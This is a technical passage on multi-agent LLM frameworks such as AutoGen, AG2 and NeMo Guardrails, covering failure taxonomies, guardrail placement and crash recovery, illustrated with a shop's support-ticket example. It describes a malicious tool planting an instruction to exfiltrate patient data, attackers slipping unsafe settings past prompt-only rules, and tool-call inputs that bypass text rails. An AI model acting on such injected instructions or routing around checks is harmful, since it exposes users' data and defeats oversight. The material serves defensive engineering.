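Wu and colleagues demonstrated AutoGen on six applications. The most relevant to checking outputs is a supply-chain assistant, rebuilt from an existing system called OptiGuide. A user might ask what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one of its roasteries. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer agent, which produces code to calculate the answer. The Commander sends the code to a Safeguard agent and runs it only if the Safeguard finds it safe. Otherwise, the code goes back to the Writer with an explanation. After a successful run, the Writer interprets the result for the user.

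To test whether the separate Safeguard helped, the researchers built a version in which one agent both wrote the code and judged its safety. They gave both versions 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured each version's F1 score. This score combines the share of unsafe code that a system catches with the share of flagged code that is actually unsafe. The separate agent raised the score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

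The multi-agent setup checked the code in a separate model call with its own instructions, so the gain may come from the second look, which a single agent could also take. The gain was smaller with the stronger model, so it is unclear how much a Safeguard would help a model from 2026. Regardless of accuracy, AutoGen cut the core workflow from over 430 lines of code to 100, which helps explain its appeal to developers.

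In a second application, agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. A pair of agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same mistake. The researchers added a third agent that gave reminders when errors began to recur, for example that an agent must find an object before examining it. On 134 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, this improved performance by 15% on average.

The third used chess to compare stating a rule in a prompt with enforcing it in a separate check. A board agent checked whether each proposed move was legal and requested another if it wasn't. When the researchers removed the board agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

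AutoGen's own developers ran these demonstrations on small sets of tasks, with models that are now several generations old. The demonstrations showed that the design could work, but not how conversations fail or whether a team of agents is worth its cost.

### How multi-agent systems fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, gave the best-known answer to the first of these, a list of 14 failure modes called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Expert annotators read about 150 records of agents at work, described what went wrong in each without using a preset list of failures, and grouped similar descriptions into types. Annotators then independently applied the draft types to the same records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, repeating the process until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect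 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which has more than 1,600 records in the latest version.

The records came from seven systems: AG2, ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Microsoft built Magentic-One on AutoGen, and AG2 also has close ties to AutoGen. The table gives each failure mode's share of all failures in the October 2025 version.

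| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); being unaware of the termination condition (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting inconsistently with stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
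| Verification | 24% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%); verifying partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the study reported 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the groups, and some later work, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quotes those figures.

In nearly a fifth of the failures, agents did not recognise when to stop or stopped too soon. Few of the failures involved an agent leaving its assigned role. The percentages are shares of the failures, not rates of failure, and would change with a different choice of systems or tasks. MAST classifies what agents do wrong while the underlying software works, so none of its 14 modes is a timeout, a lost reply or a crash.

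Some failure modes depend on how the agents share a process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a follow-up on agents that keep private records, argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. Separate contexts cause other problems, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

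Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. The first was a pair of AG2 agents that solved school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, the original pair got 84.75% right. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised this to 89.75%. A new team with separate agents for solving, coding and verifying scored 85.5%, a gain over the original pair that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score by between four and five percentage points. The clearer prompt was the simpler change and worked at least as well as the new team.

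The second was ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. It originally succeeded on 8 of 32 small programming projects (25.0%). Clearer role instructions raised this to 11 (34.4%). Letting the agents revisit earlier work until a senior agent confirmed that the work satisfied the reviews raised it to 13 (40.6%).

### Comparing a team with a single agent

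A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to account for the number of model calls, because a team makes more of them than one agent answering once. A single agent could use as many calls to answer several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies. On average, teams of agents scored 3.2 percentage points below a single agent that answered once, and 4.2 points below single agents that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Many teams did better than the single answer, but in 53 of the 123 wins that the audit could also compare with a sampled baseline, the advantage disappeared.

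In one of the nine studies, a single agent averaged 67.0% across 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a majority vote among the same five agents, taken before they had read each other's answers, reached 74.7%. The improvement came from having five answers, and debating reduced it.

*PACE* uses a simple model to explain how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy then falls whenever it starts above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Accuracy that starts at 80% drops to 78% after one round, even though a wrong agent is more likely to be corrected than a right one is to be misled.

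Conversation can add information only if some agents know things that others do not. Agents that all receive the same prompt can help one another think, but they have no new facts to share. But splitting the evidence among agents is not enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence for a four-way choice and had them debate. With the experiment's open-weight model, the agents scored below random guessing.

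Two other studies found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent teams equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much computing as a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9% each.

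*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, found small gains from multi-agent methods when it compared methods using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. The best results were 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a method that combines the outputs of five models. The five-model method's advantage may come as much from the variety of models as from their interaction.

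Most of this work concerns questions with a single answer, but AutoGen's users often want agents that act. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, revised 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested such agents on six benchmarks that require tools or repeated interaction. They ran nine models in five arrangements, from a single agent to teams with and without an orchestrator, and gave every arrangement the same tools and the same maximum total number of steps.

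The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can research different sources in parallel, a team with an orchestrator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8%. The best team scored 34.6%, and agents that worked separately without comparing results scored 17.0%. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

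Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, so the 45% figure is a rough guide at most. The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate of extra work based on the logs. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

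The case for teams is stronger on very long tasks, where a single agent may lose track of the history, though handing the work to a fresh agent risks losing information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off and derives a task length beyond which splitting the work is better, provided that the gain from fresh agents exceeds the loss from a handoff. Tran and Kiela's theory also predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. The point at which splitting the work helps may differ between models. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of writing code with mathematical proofs of correctness, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but did worse than a single sequence of steps for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

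The cracked-lamp complaint is short, and each step in handling it depends on the one before. For example, the reply cannot quote a ticket number until the ticket exists. The task is more like the Minecraft wall than financial research, so the shop would probably do better with one agent and a separate check on the draft.

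## Checks between agents and before tool calls

A developer can use Guardrails and AutoGen together, because AutoGen's tools are ordinary Python functions and a function can call a Guard. The shop's `open_ticket` could check the summary of a complaint before it contacts the ticketing system:

```python
def open_ticket(address: str, summary: str) -> str:
    summary_guard.validate(summary)  # raises an error if a check fails
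    return ticketing_system.create(address, summary)
```

If the Guard's validators use the `exception` action, a summary that fails validation stops the function at its first line, so no ticket opens. The shop could also run a Guard on the customer's email or on the final reply, where it would catch different errors.

The two approaches partly overlap. Some conversation frameworks have checks of their own, and some checking libraries also control the conversation.

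### Checks that choose the next speaker

In AG2 Classic, a failed check can change who speaks next. AG2's *Guardrails* describes checks that use either a regular expression, which matches a pattern of characters, or a question to a language model. The developer attaches a check to an agent's incoming or outgoing messages and names a target agent. If the check detects a problem, AG2 displays a short notice and gives the target agent the next turn. A Guard instead repairs or rejects the text and leaves the choice of speaker to the application.

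In AG2's example, a user asks a support agent for help hacking into an ex-partner's email. A check on incoming messages sends the request to an escalation agent, which declines it. One pattern the check uses looks for "hack", "crack", "phish" and a few other terms. It would also match the shop customer's complaint about a cracked lamp, because "cracked" contains "crack", and the customer would be sent to an agent instructed to decline harmful requests politely. The agent's model might recognise the mistake, but the agent could not open a ticket unless the developer had given it that tool.

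AG2's *Safeguards* describes a broader feature that applies one policy to a whole team. Each rule names a sender and a receiver, which may be agents, tools, models or users, and either blocks a message or masks part of it. In the documentation's example, a hospital's agents look up patients with diabetes and write them reminders. One rule masks phone and social security numbers before a planning agent reads them. The tool that writes the reminders is deliberately malicious and adds an instruction to send patient data to an outside address. Another rule replaces the tool's entire output with a warning, so the agent never reads the instruction. This also removes the reminders, and the run ends without a usable message for either patient.

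### Message types in AutoGen

AutoGen's lower-level interface checks the type of each message passed between agents. Microsoft's *Message and Communication* explains that an agent can have several message handlers, each for one type of message, and that AutoGen routes each message to the handler for its type. The shop's ticket agent could send a `TicketOpened` message containing the ticket number and the customer's address. If the drafting agent had a handler only for this type, it could not start work on a vague sentence such as "The ticket should be ready soon."

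This check is exact and needs no model call, but like a schema, it can accept a `TicketOpened` message whose number belongs to no ticket. Developers also need to plan for messages that match no handler. According to Microsoft's *autogen_core.components*, a 2024 version of the library only logged these messages by default. The drafting agent would then do nothing, and the customer would get no reply.

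### Rules for a whole dialogue

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, combines text checks with control of the conversation. It calls its checks rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents fetched to help the model, execution rails for the inputs and results of tools, and output rails for the reply. Dialog rails steer the conversation itself, in three steps that NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes:

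1. NeMo Guardrails searches the developer's example messages for those most similar to the user's message, then asks a model to state the user's intent in a standard form, such as "report damaged item".
2. If the developer has written a flow for that intent, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise, a model proposes a step based on the most similar flows.
3. If the developer has written a message for that step, the user receives it word for word. Otherwise, a model writes one.

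The shop could write a flow that asks for an order number before anything else happens. Ordinary code runs the flow, so this is more reliable than putting the same rule in a prompt. But the model has to label the customer's message first, and if it labels the lamp complaint as a question about lamps for sale, NeMo Guardrails may run the wrong flow.

Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, placed a NeMo Guardrails agent around a conversation between users and two other agents, one of which writes requests to a catalogue of satellite images. When the agents had only safety instructions in their prompts, attackers posing as engineers occasionally got settings such as `max_retry=9999` into a request. The NeMo agent intercepted every attack in the tests, but this result means little without a false-alarm rate, because blocking every message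 would also stop every attack. The researchers found the resulting conversation "overly rigid" and ran their remaining experiments without the NeMo agent.

### Four places to check a ticket

The shop can place a check at four points in its handling of the cracked lamp. For each point, the table lists the information available and the errors that a check elsewhere would miss or find too late.

| Position | Information available | Errors to catch here |
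|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | The email, before any model has read it | Card numbers or hidden instructions that should not reach the model |
| Model's text | The draft reply and the conversation so far | A rude sentence or an unauthorised promise of a refund |
| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and inputs, and the conversation so far | A ticket with the wrong address, before it exists |
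| Tool's result | The ticketing system's response | A ticket created under another customer's name, despite a correct request |

A check on the email has the least evidence of an error, because the email may be harmless and contain no sign that the model will later miscopy the address. A check on the proposed call can compare the address in the call with the sender's and stop the call if they differ.

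The tool's result is the only one of the four that comes from the ticketing system. Checking it is too late to prevent a bad ticket, but it can stop the agent from quoting the wrong number to the customer. It can also remove hidden instructions, as in the hospital example. If the connection fails before the response arrives, there is no result to check.

A check on the draft reply can stop only the email, because the ticketing system has already created the ticket by the time the agent writes the reply. If a Guard rejects the draft and reasks the model, only the wording of the reply changes. If the Guard raises an exception instead, the shop has a ticket but no email, and an application that then reruns the whole task may open a second ticket.

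Several frameworks let a person approve a tool call before it runs. Microsoft's *User Approval for Tool Execution using Intervention Handler* shows how to do this in AutoGen, with code that intercepts the call and asks the user for permission. AG2's *Approval Required* recommends the same step for irreversible, expensive or sensitive actions, such as sending emails and making payments. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop* describes a similar approval wrapper for functions in Agent Framework. Approval suits occasional large payments better than opening routine tickets, because reading every call could take staff as long as opening the tickets themselves.

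### Running at the right time but reading the wrong field

A check that runs before a tool call can still miss a problem in the call. NVIDIA offers a component that adds NeMo Guardrails to agents built with the LangChain framework. It runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every model response, before any requested tool runs. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, these rails read only a message's text, not the separate field that contains a tool call's inputs. A tool call to send an email containing a social security number would therefore pass. Tool results also bypass the input rails.

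NVIDIA recommends keeping the output rails on to check the final reply, but that check runs too late to stop a tool from sending an email. The output rails can also wrongly flag a message that requests a tool, because such messages often contain no text and some checks treat an empty message as a violation. Developers can avoid this by turning the output rails off, but they then lose the check on the final reply.

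### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much checks before tool calls help. The researchers are from Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and Iowa State University. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, the researchers altered the simulated tool responses, for example by leaving out data or adding hidden instructions. They ran six models in three frameworks: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara's own. An agent passed a scenario only if both its tool calls and its final answer were correct.

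The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara, scored 74.8%. The choice of framework changed a model's average by less than four points. The number of dependent steps had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3% on scenarios with one step and 51.2% on those with seven.

Naik and colleagues sorted the incorrect tool use into five types. For each type, the table gives an example from the shop and the range of its share across all models and frameworks.

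| Failure | Example in the shop | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required tool call | The agent replies without opening a ticket | 36–57% |
| Repeating a tool call | It keeps searching old tickets, expecting a different result | 20–32% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | It searches old tickets when it should open a new one | 13–25% |
| Giving invalid or missing inputs | It requests a ticket without an address | 5–17% |
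| Calling tools in the wrong order | It sends the reply before opening the ticket | 1–4% |

The researchers conclude that stronger models tend to leave out calls, while weaker ones choose badly or repeat themselves. Their data fit this only loosely. GPT-OSS-120B was among the lowest scorers, but missing calls made up about 55% of its failures, nearly the same share as for GPT-5.2 Pro.

They then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex. The first checks a proposed call's inputs against the tool's schema and the context. The second looks for required tools the agent has skipped, and the third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. All three run at the same time before each tool step. If any finds a problem, the agent receives the reasons and revises its plan, up to two times. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

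The guardrails raised the scores of all six models, by between 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding safety instructions to the prompt did less for every model, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed and caused failures in only 2 of the 429 it had passed, raising its success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Random variation between runs should fix about as many scenarios as it causes to fail, so most of this gain is probably real.

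Four fifths of the failures remained, perhaps partly because the guardrails run only when the agent proposes a tool call. If the agent skips its last required call and goes straight to the answer, the guardrails have nothing to check, and missing calls are the most common failure. Comparing the final reply with a list of the calls made could catch some of these failures, such as an agent promising a ticket in an email without having called `open_ticket`.

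Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the judgement in all three guardrails, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based. The same model wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails may score better than they would with a different grader. Human annotators reviewed the scenarios, and the grader agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

### Refusing and recovering

Blocking a tool call leaves the task unfinished. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated car, where doing nothing can cause a crash. A language model reads a text description of the road and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

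The study compared several guardrails on three open-source models of increasing size. One, based on Meta's LlamaGuard, predicted whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, stopped the run. Stopping runs early gave it the lowest crash rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. Adding a fallback policy that took over the steering when the guardrail detected danger did not help much, even with a policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way.

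The guardrail called on the fallback too late. Suppose the car needs three steps to steer around an obstacle and is two steps away. The next action will not cause a crash, so a monitor that looks one step ahead finds nothing wrong, but a crash is already unavoidable. To express this, let ℓ(*s*) be the distance from failure when the car is in state *s*, with a negative value once it has failed. The safety value of a state is

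*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(*s*ₜ)],

the closest the car comes to failure if it drives as safely as possible from then on. In the example, ℓ is still positive after the next action, but *V* is already negative. A guardrail has to act while *V* is at least zero.

The researchers' own guardrail, ReGuard, learns an estimate of this value together with a fallback policy. It lets an action through if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. However, its estimates were too optimistic, so it caught only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

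Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a task closer to the shop's, in which an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model it was based on succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so a capable general model may already be able to recover on some tasks. Training a guardrail like ReGuard requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly, and most businesses do not have one.

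For the shop, stopping is usually safe before the ticket opens. Stopping after that leaves the customer with a ticket they do not know about, so a suitable fallback would pass the ticket number and the rejected draft to a member of staff.

### Combining the checks

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, in which a large model chooses tools and actions, and a smaller one writes the reply using only the actions and sources it receives. Airbnb checks the request before the large model starts, then each tool call, and finally the reply. Specialised models screen requests for unsafe content, while ordinary code enforces rules such as which actions a reply may mention. According to the paper, Airbnb wanted its own backend code to control routing, fallbacks and the placement of checks, and frameworks such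 as AutoGen did not offer this control in the form it needed.

Each action has an identifier, and the code rejects any reply that contains an identifier not on the list. Because the list is finite, the code can enforce this rule exactly. In a replay of about 1,000 turns from real conversations, the share of replies with invented actions fell from 2.14% under the old system to zero. Facts about the customer were harder to control, and errors in attributing them rose from 0.12% to 6.19%, partly because the smaller model sometimes generated values it had not received.

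Adding checks also adds false alarms. If four checks each independently stopped 2% of legitimate requests, together they would stop 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of them. Additional checks may also help less than expected, because checks that use the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

### A duplicate ticket that passes every check

The shop could check all four positions and borrow Airbnb's rule, so that a reply may quote only a ticket number that the ticketing system has returned. These checks could still let through the duplicate from the earlier example, in which the response for ticket 4812 is lost and a second call creates ticket 4813.

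The conversation history shows the first request but not whether it succeeded, so a check on the second call has no sound basis for allowing or blocking it. If the check allows the call, the remaining checks pass because the reply quotes a number that the system returned.

To choose correctly, the shop's code needs a record that links the complaint to any ticket already opened for it. A validator's result covers only the data it checked, and an AutoGen message contains only what an agent sent. Version 1.0 of AG2 comes closer to providing this record, because its central hub logs the messages that pass through it. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* explains that developers can replay this log and choose whether to store it permanently. But the log would also lack ticket 4812, because the ticket's number never reached an agent.

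## What each tool does when a call fails or the process stops

Guardrails retries certain failed model calls. AutoGen passes errors between agents, ends a group chat when an agent fails, and can save a team's history. None of this fault-handling code checks the ticketing system, so the shop can still end up with two tickets for one lamp after a fault.

### How Guardrails retries a model call

When Guardrails makes the call to the model, it can repeat a call that fails. Guardrails AI lists the errors that lead to a retry:

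- a failed connection (`APIConnectionError`)
- a general error at the model provider (`APIError`)
- a request from the provider to try again (`TryAgain`)
- a timeout (`Timeout`)
- too many requests in a short period (`RateLimitError`)
- an unavailable service (`ServiceUnavailableError`)
- a response with an incorrect structure

Guardrails waits longer before each retry (exponential backoff), which gives an overloaded service time to recover. It stops retrying once the wait between requests reaches 60 seconds. If the first wait is one second and each later wait is twice as long, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. The next would be 64, so Guardrails stops after seven attempts and about a minute of waiting. This is long enough for a brief overload to pass, but not a half-hour outage.

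Any other error raises an exception whose message includes the original error. An invalid password for the model provider's service, for example, will still be invalid on the next attempt, so retrying would only delay the exception.

Guardrails can therefore handle some faults. If the model provider is briefly unavailable while the shop's agent drafts a reply, the customer may just get the email a few seconds late.

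Retrying is safe here because a model call normally has no side effect apart from its cost. If the connection drops after the provider generates a reply but before it arrives, the shop pays for two drafts and uses one. Guardrails also lets developers supply their own function for calling a model, and a function that Guardrails may retry should only generate text. If the function ran a whole agent, including `open_ticket`, and a model call timed out after the ticket was opened, a retry would start the function from the beginning and could open a second ticket.

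The list of errors is also out of date, because all the named errors belong to `openai.error`, a module that OpenAI removed from its Python library in version 1.0, in November 2023. Guardrails AI says Guardrails now supports more than 100 models through LiteLLM, a library that gives models from different providers a common interface. Developers should simulate a timeout with their own provider and installed version before relying on the retries.

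Guardrails does not retry tools. In the version of `open_ticket` that contains a Guard, the Guard finishes checking the summary before the request to the ticketing system begins, so if that request times out, the error comes from the shop's own code. Guardrails keeps a history of failed validations in the Guard object, which is held in the program's memory. A crash erases this history unless the application has copied it elsewhere.

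### What happens when an AutoGen tool fails

AutoGen turns many tool errors into text for the model. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core.tools._static_workbench*, a call to a nonexistent tool, such as `open_tickets`, returns the text "Tool open_tickets not found" and a flag that marks the result as an error. A helper in the same file converts exceptions into text, so if `open_ticket` raises an exception, the agent gets an error message instead of a ticket number and the conversation continues.

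This works well when the model can correct the mistake. If it misspells a tool name, it can request the right one. If a Guard inside `open_ticket` rejects the summary, the model receives the exception as text and can try again with a better summary, much as it would after a reask.

A message such as "Connection timed out" is less helpful because it doesn't show whether the ticket exists. The model may call the tool again, report a failure or continue without a ticket number. By default, AutoGen also sends the tool's output to the team as the agent's message, so the drafting agent may write a reply based on the timeout message.

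The developer has little control over which errors go to the model. In Microsoft's *Improved tool documentation, explicit field for error, and error filtering* (2025), an entry in AutoGen's issue tracker, a user complained that the documentation covered only successful tool calls. The user also asked for an option to pass some errors to the model and stop the run on others. With such an option, the shop could let the model correct a bad address but hand every timeout to a member of staff. The entry remains open.

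Unlike Guardrails, AutoGen has no list of model errors that it retries. Microsoft's *Auto Recovery Logic for chat completion clients* (2024), another open entry, requests configurable retries after a model provider's server fails temporarily. It also reports that even a rate-limit error did not always lead to a retry. Some libraries that connect AutoGen to a model retry certain errors themselves, so the behaviour depends on the library and its settings.

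### Direct messages and broadcasts

An exception that AutoGen does not turn into text, such as one from a failed model call or a bug in a custom agent, interrupts the agent. The effect depends on whether the agent was handling a direct message or a broadcast.

A direct message in AutoGen works like a function call, and the sender waits for an answer. According to Microsoft, if the receiving agent raises an exception, AutoGen returns it to the sender. The sender's code can catch it and try something else.

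A broadcast goes to every agent that subscribes to its topic, and the publisher gets no response. If a receiving agent fails, AutoGen logs the exception but does not return it to the publisher. For example, if the shop's ticket agent broadcasts a `TicketOpened` message and the drafting agent fails while handling it, the customer gets no email and the failure appears only in the log.

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime* shows how AutoGen's standard runtime, which delivers messages within one process, produces this difference. For a direct message, the runtime attaches the exception to the response the sender is waiting for. For a broadcast, it checks the `ignore_unhandled_exceptions` setting, which is true by default. If a developer sets it to false, the runtime stores the exception and raises it when it processes the next message or when the application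 stops the runtime. The exception then reaches the application, but not the agent that published the message.

AutoGen calls an approval step or other check on messages an intervention handler. If a handler raises an exception while examining a direct message, the sender receives the exception. If it raises one while examining a broadcast, the runtime logs the error and never delivers the message. The runtime does not notify the publisher, although according to a comment in the code it should.

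Three other details matter when something breaks:

- **No time limit.** The function for sending a direct message has no timeout setting. If the receiving agent waits forever for a tool, the sender waits too, until the tool's own code gives up or the application cancels the message.
- **New message IDs.** AutoGen gives each message a random identifier unless the caller supplies one. If an agent sends the same request twice, the two copies have different identifiers and AutoGen delivers both.
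- **A queue in memory.** Messages wait in the process's memory until an agent handles them. Calling `stop()` lets the current message finish and discards the rest, while `stop_when_idle()` waits for the queue to empty. A crash loses the whole queue.

Microsoft describes this runtime as suitable for development and standalone applications.

### How an error ends a group chat

A group chat relies on broadcasts, so under the default setting an agent could fail and leave the rest of the team waiting. Unless the developer supplies a runtime, AutoGen avoids this by creating one for each team with `ignore_unhandled_exceptions` set to false. According to a comment in the group-chat code, ignoring these exceptions would hide errors and end the team's work early.

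AutoGen also reports the error through the chat itself. Suppose the drafting agent's model call fails. Microsoft's *Stop run when an error occured in a group chat*, a change to AutoGen's code, introduced these steps:

1. The code around the drafting agent catches the exception and broadcasts a `GroupChatError` message to the manager. The message contains the error's type, its text and a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to it.
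2. The manager puts a notice in the team's output queue that the chat has ended with an error.
3. The team's `run` method reads the notice and raises a `RuntimeError` in the application.

GitLink's *Commit Graph*, a copy of AutoGen's change history, dates the change to 1 April 2025, the day before version 0.5.0. Before the change, a team using a developer-supplied runtime could wait forever after an error, according to a comment in the old code. This is a good reason to upgrade from versions before 0.5.0.

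The new behaviour is a clear improvement, because the application can detect that the run has failed. But AutoGen does not retry the agent's turn or let another agent take over, so the application has to handle the failure. Every error reaches the application as a `RuntimeError`, with the original type only in the text. Code that should retry a timeout but report a bug has to search that text to tell them apart.

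The `run` method also returns no result after an error. If the ticket agent has already opened ticket 4812, the application does not get back the messages that contain the ticket number. An application that uses `run_stream` receives each message as the team produces it, so it can keep the number. If the application discards the team and submits the complaint to a new one, the new ticket agent has no record of 4812 and will probably open another ticket.

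### Cancelling a run

An application can also stop a run on purpose, for instance when a customer closes the chat window. AutoGen supports both abrupt and graceful stops.

The application can stop a team abruptly with a cancellation token, an object that it passes to `run` and can trigger at any time. Microsoft warns that this may leave the team "in an inconsistent state" and may not reset the termination condition. The danger comes from interrupting an agent partway through its turn. If the ticket agent has already sent its request to the ticketing system, cancelling does not withdraw the request. The system may create ticket 4812 after the cancellation, and the team's history may not contain the ticket number.

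A termination condition that has not reset can also end a team's next task early. If a team has a limit of 25 messages, the application cancels it after 20, and the count does not reset, the team may have only five messages left for its next task.

The application can stop a run gently by switching on `ExternalTermination`, a termination condition. The manager checks termination conditions between turns, so the current agent finishes first and its response enters the history. This is safer for the shop, but it cannot stop an agent that is stuck in the middle of a turn. If a tool never returns, cancellation is the only way to stop the run.

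AutoGen also has experimental methods for pausing and resuming a team. They notify each agent, but by default an agent does nothing in response. Even if a developer writes code to handle these notifications, a paused team stays in memory and is lost if the process crashes.

### What `save_state` stores

An application can call `save_state` to keep a team's progress after a process ends. Microsoft's *Managing State* demonstrates this with a one-agent team that writes a poem. After a reset, the agent cannot give the poem's last line, but it quotes the line correctly once the application loads the saved state.

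`save_state` returns a Python dictionary, which is still in memory. The application has to write it to a file or database, and AutoGen does not do this automatically after each turn. The fields in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.state* show what the dictionary contains:

| Part of the team | Saved information |
|---|---|
| Any group-chat manager | The shared messages and the number of the current turn |
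| Round-robin manager | The position of the next speaker in the list |
| Selector manager | The previous speaker |
| Swarm manager | The current speaker |
| Magentic-One orchestrator | The task, known facts, plan, and counts of rounds and stalls |
| Standard assistant agent | The messages that its model reads |
| Code around each agent | Messages that have arrived but that the agent has not yet handled |

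This is enough to continue a conversation, as the poem example shows, but the dictionary has no field for a termination condition's progress, so a team with a 25-message limit may restart its count after loading. The dictionary also omits messages still in the runtime's queue and any tool call in progress.

The largest omission from the saved state is the current state of outside systems. If the saved messages contain the ticket number 4812, they show only that an agent once received that number. Loading them does not check whether the ticket still exists, and someone on staff may have closed it since. Restoring an older state also does not undo the team's actions in outside systems. If a team is restored to a point before it opened a ticket, the ticket will still be in the ticketing system, but the team will have no record of it.

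Custom agents save and load an empty state by default. Suppose the shop writes its own ticket agent in Python and keeps a list of open tickets in one of the agent's variables. Unless the developer has written methods to save and load the list, `save_state` will succeed without including it, and the list will be empty after a restart.

Changes to the team can also prevent a saved state from loading. AutoGen identifies each agent's saved state by the agent's name and raises an error if a current agent has no entry. An application that renames `ticket_agent` to `support_agent` can no longer load its older states. Version 0.4.9 also changed the format, so states saved by earlier versions may not load.

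### Saving during a run

Microsoft's pages appear inconsistent on whether an application can save a running team. According to the documentation, when a team's `UserProxyAgent` asks a person for input, the team is in an unstable state "that cannot be saved or resumed" while it waits for the answer.

In the current code, `save_state` does not check whether the team is running, so an application can call it in the middle of a run. Microsoft warns that the resulting state may be inconsistent and recommends waiting until the team has stopped. `load_state` raises an error if the team is running.

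The inconsistency can arise because AutoGen collects each agent's state in turn, then the manager's. If the ticket agent finishes its turn during this process, the manager's saved history may include the ticket number while the ticket agent's saved state does not. When the application loads these states, the agents start with different records of the same conversation.

For a long wait, such as an approval that may take until the next morning, the documentation recommends ending the run, saving the state, and starting another run when the answer arrives. To save more often, an application can set `max_turns=1`, which stops the team after every turn, and save a consistent state before starting the next. The turn count restarts at zero with each run, but a round-robin team continues with the next agent in the list.

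### A crash that leaves two tickets

Saving after every turn does not protect the shop from a crash during a turn. Suppose the shop saves this way and also has a Guard in `open_ticket` and another on the final reply. The customer with the cracked lamp writes in, and the process crashes before the turn ends.

| Step | Event | Tickets that exist | Ticket number in the saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
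| 1 | The application saves the team's state and submits the complaint | None | None |
| 2 | The ticket agent requests `open_ticket`, and the summary passes the Guard | None | None |
| 3 | The ticketing system creates ticket 4812 | 4812 | None |
| 4 | The process crashes before the application saves the result | 4812 | None |
| 5 | A new process loads the state from step 1 and submits the complaint again | 4812 | None |
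| 6 | The ticket agent requests `open_ticket`, and the summary passes the Guard | 4812 | None |
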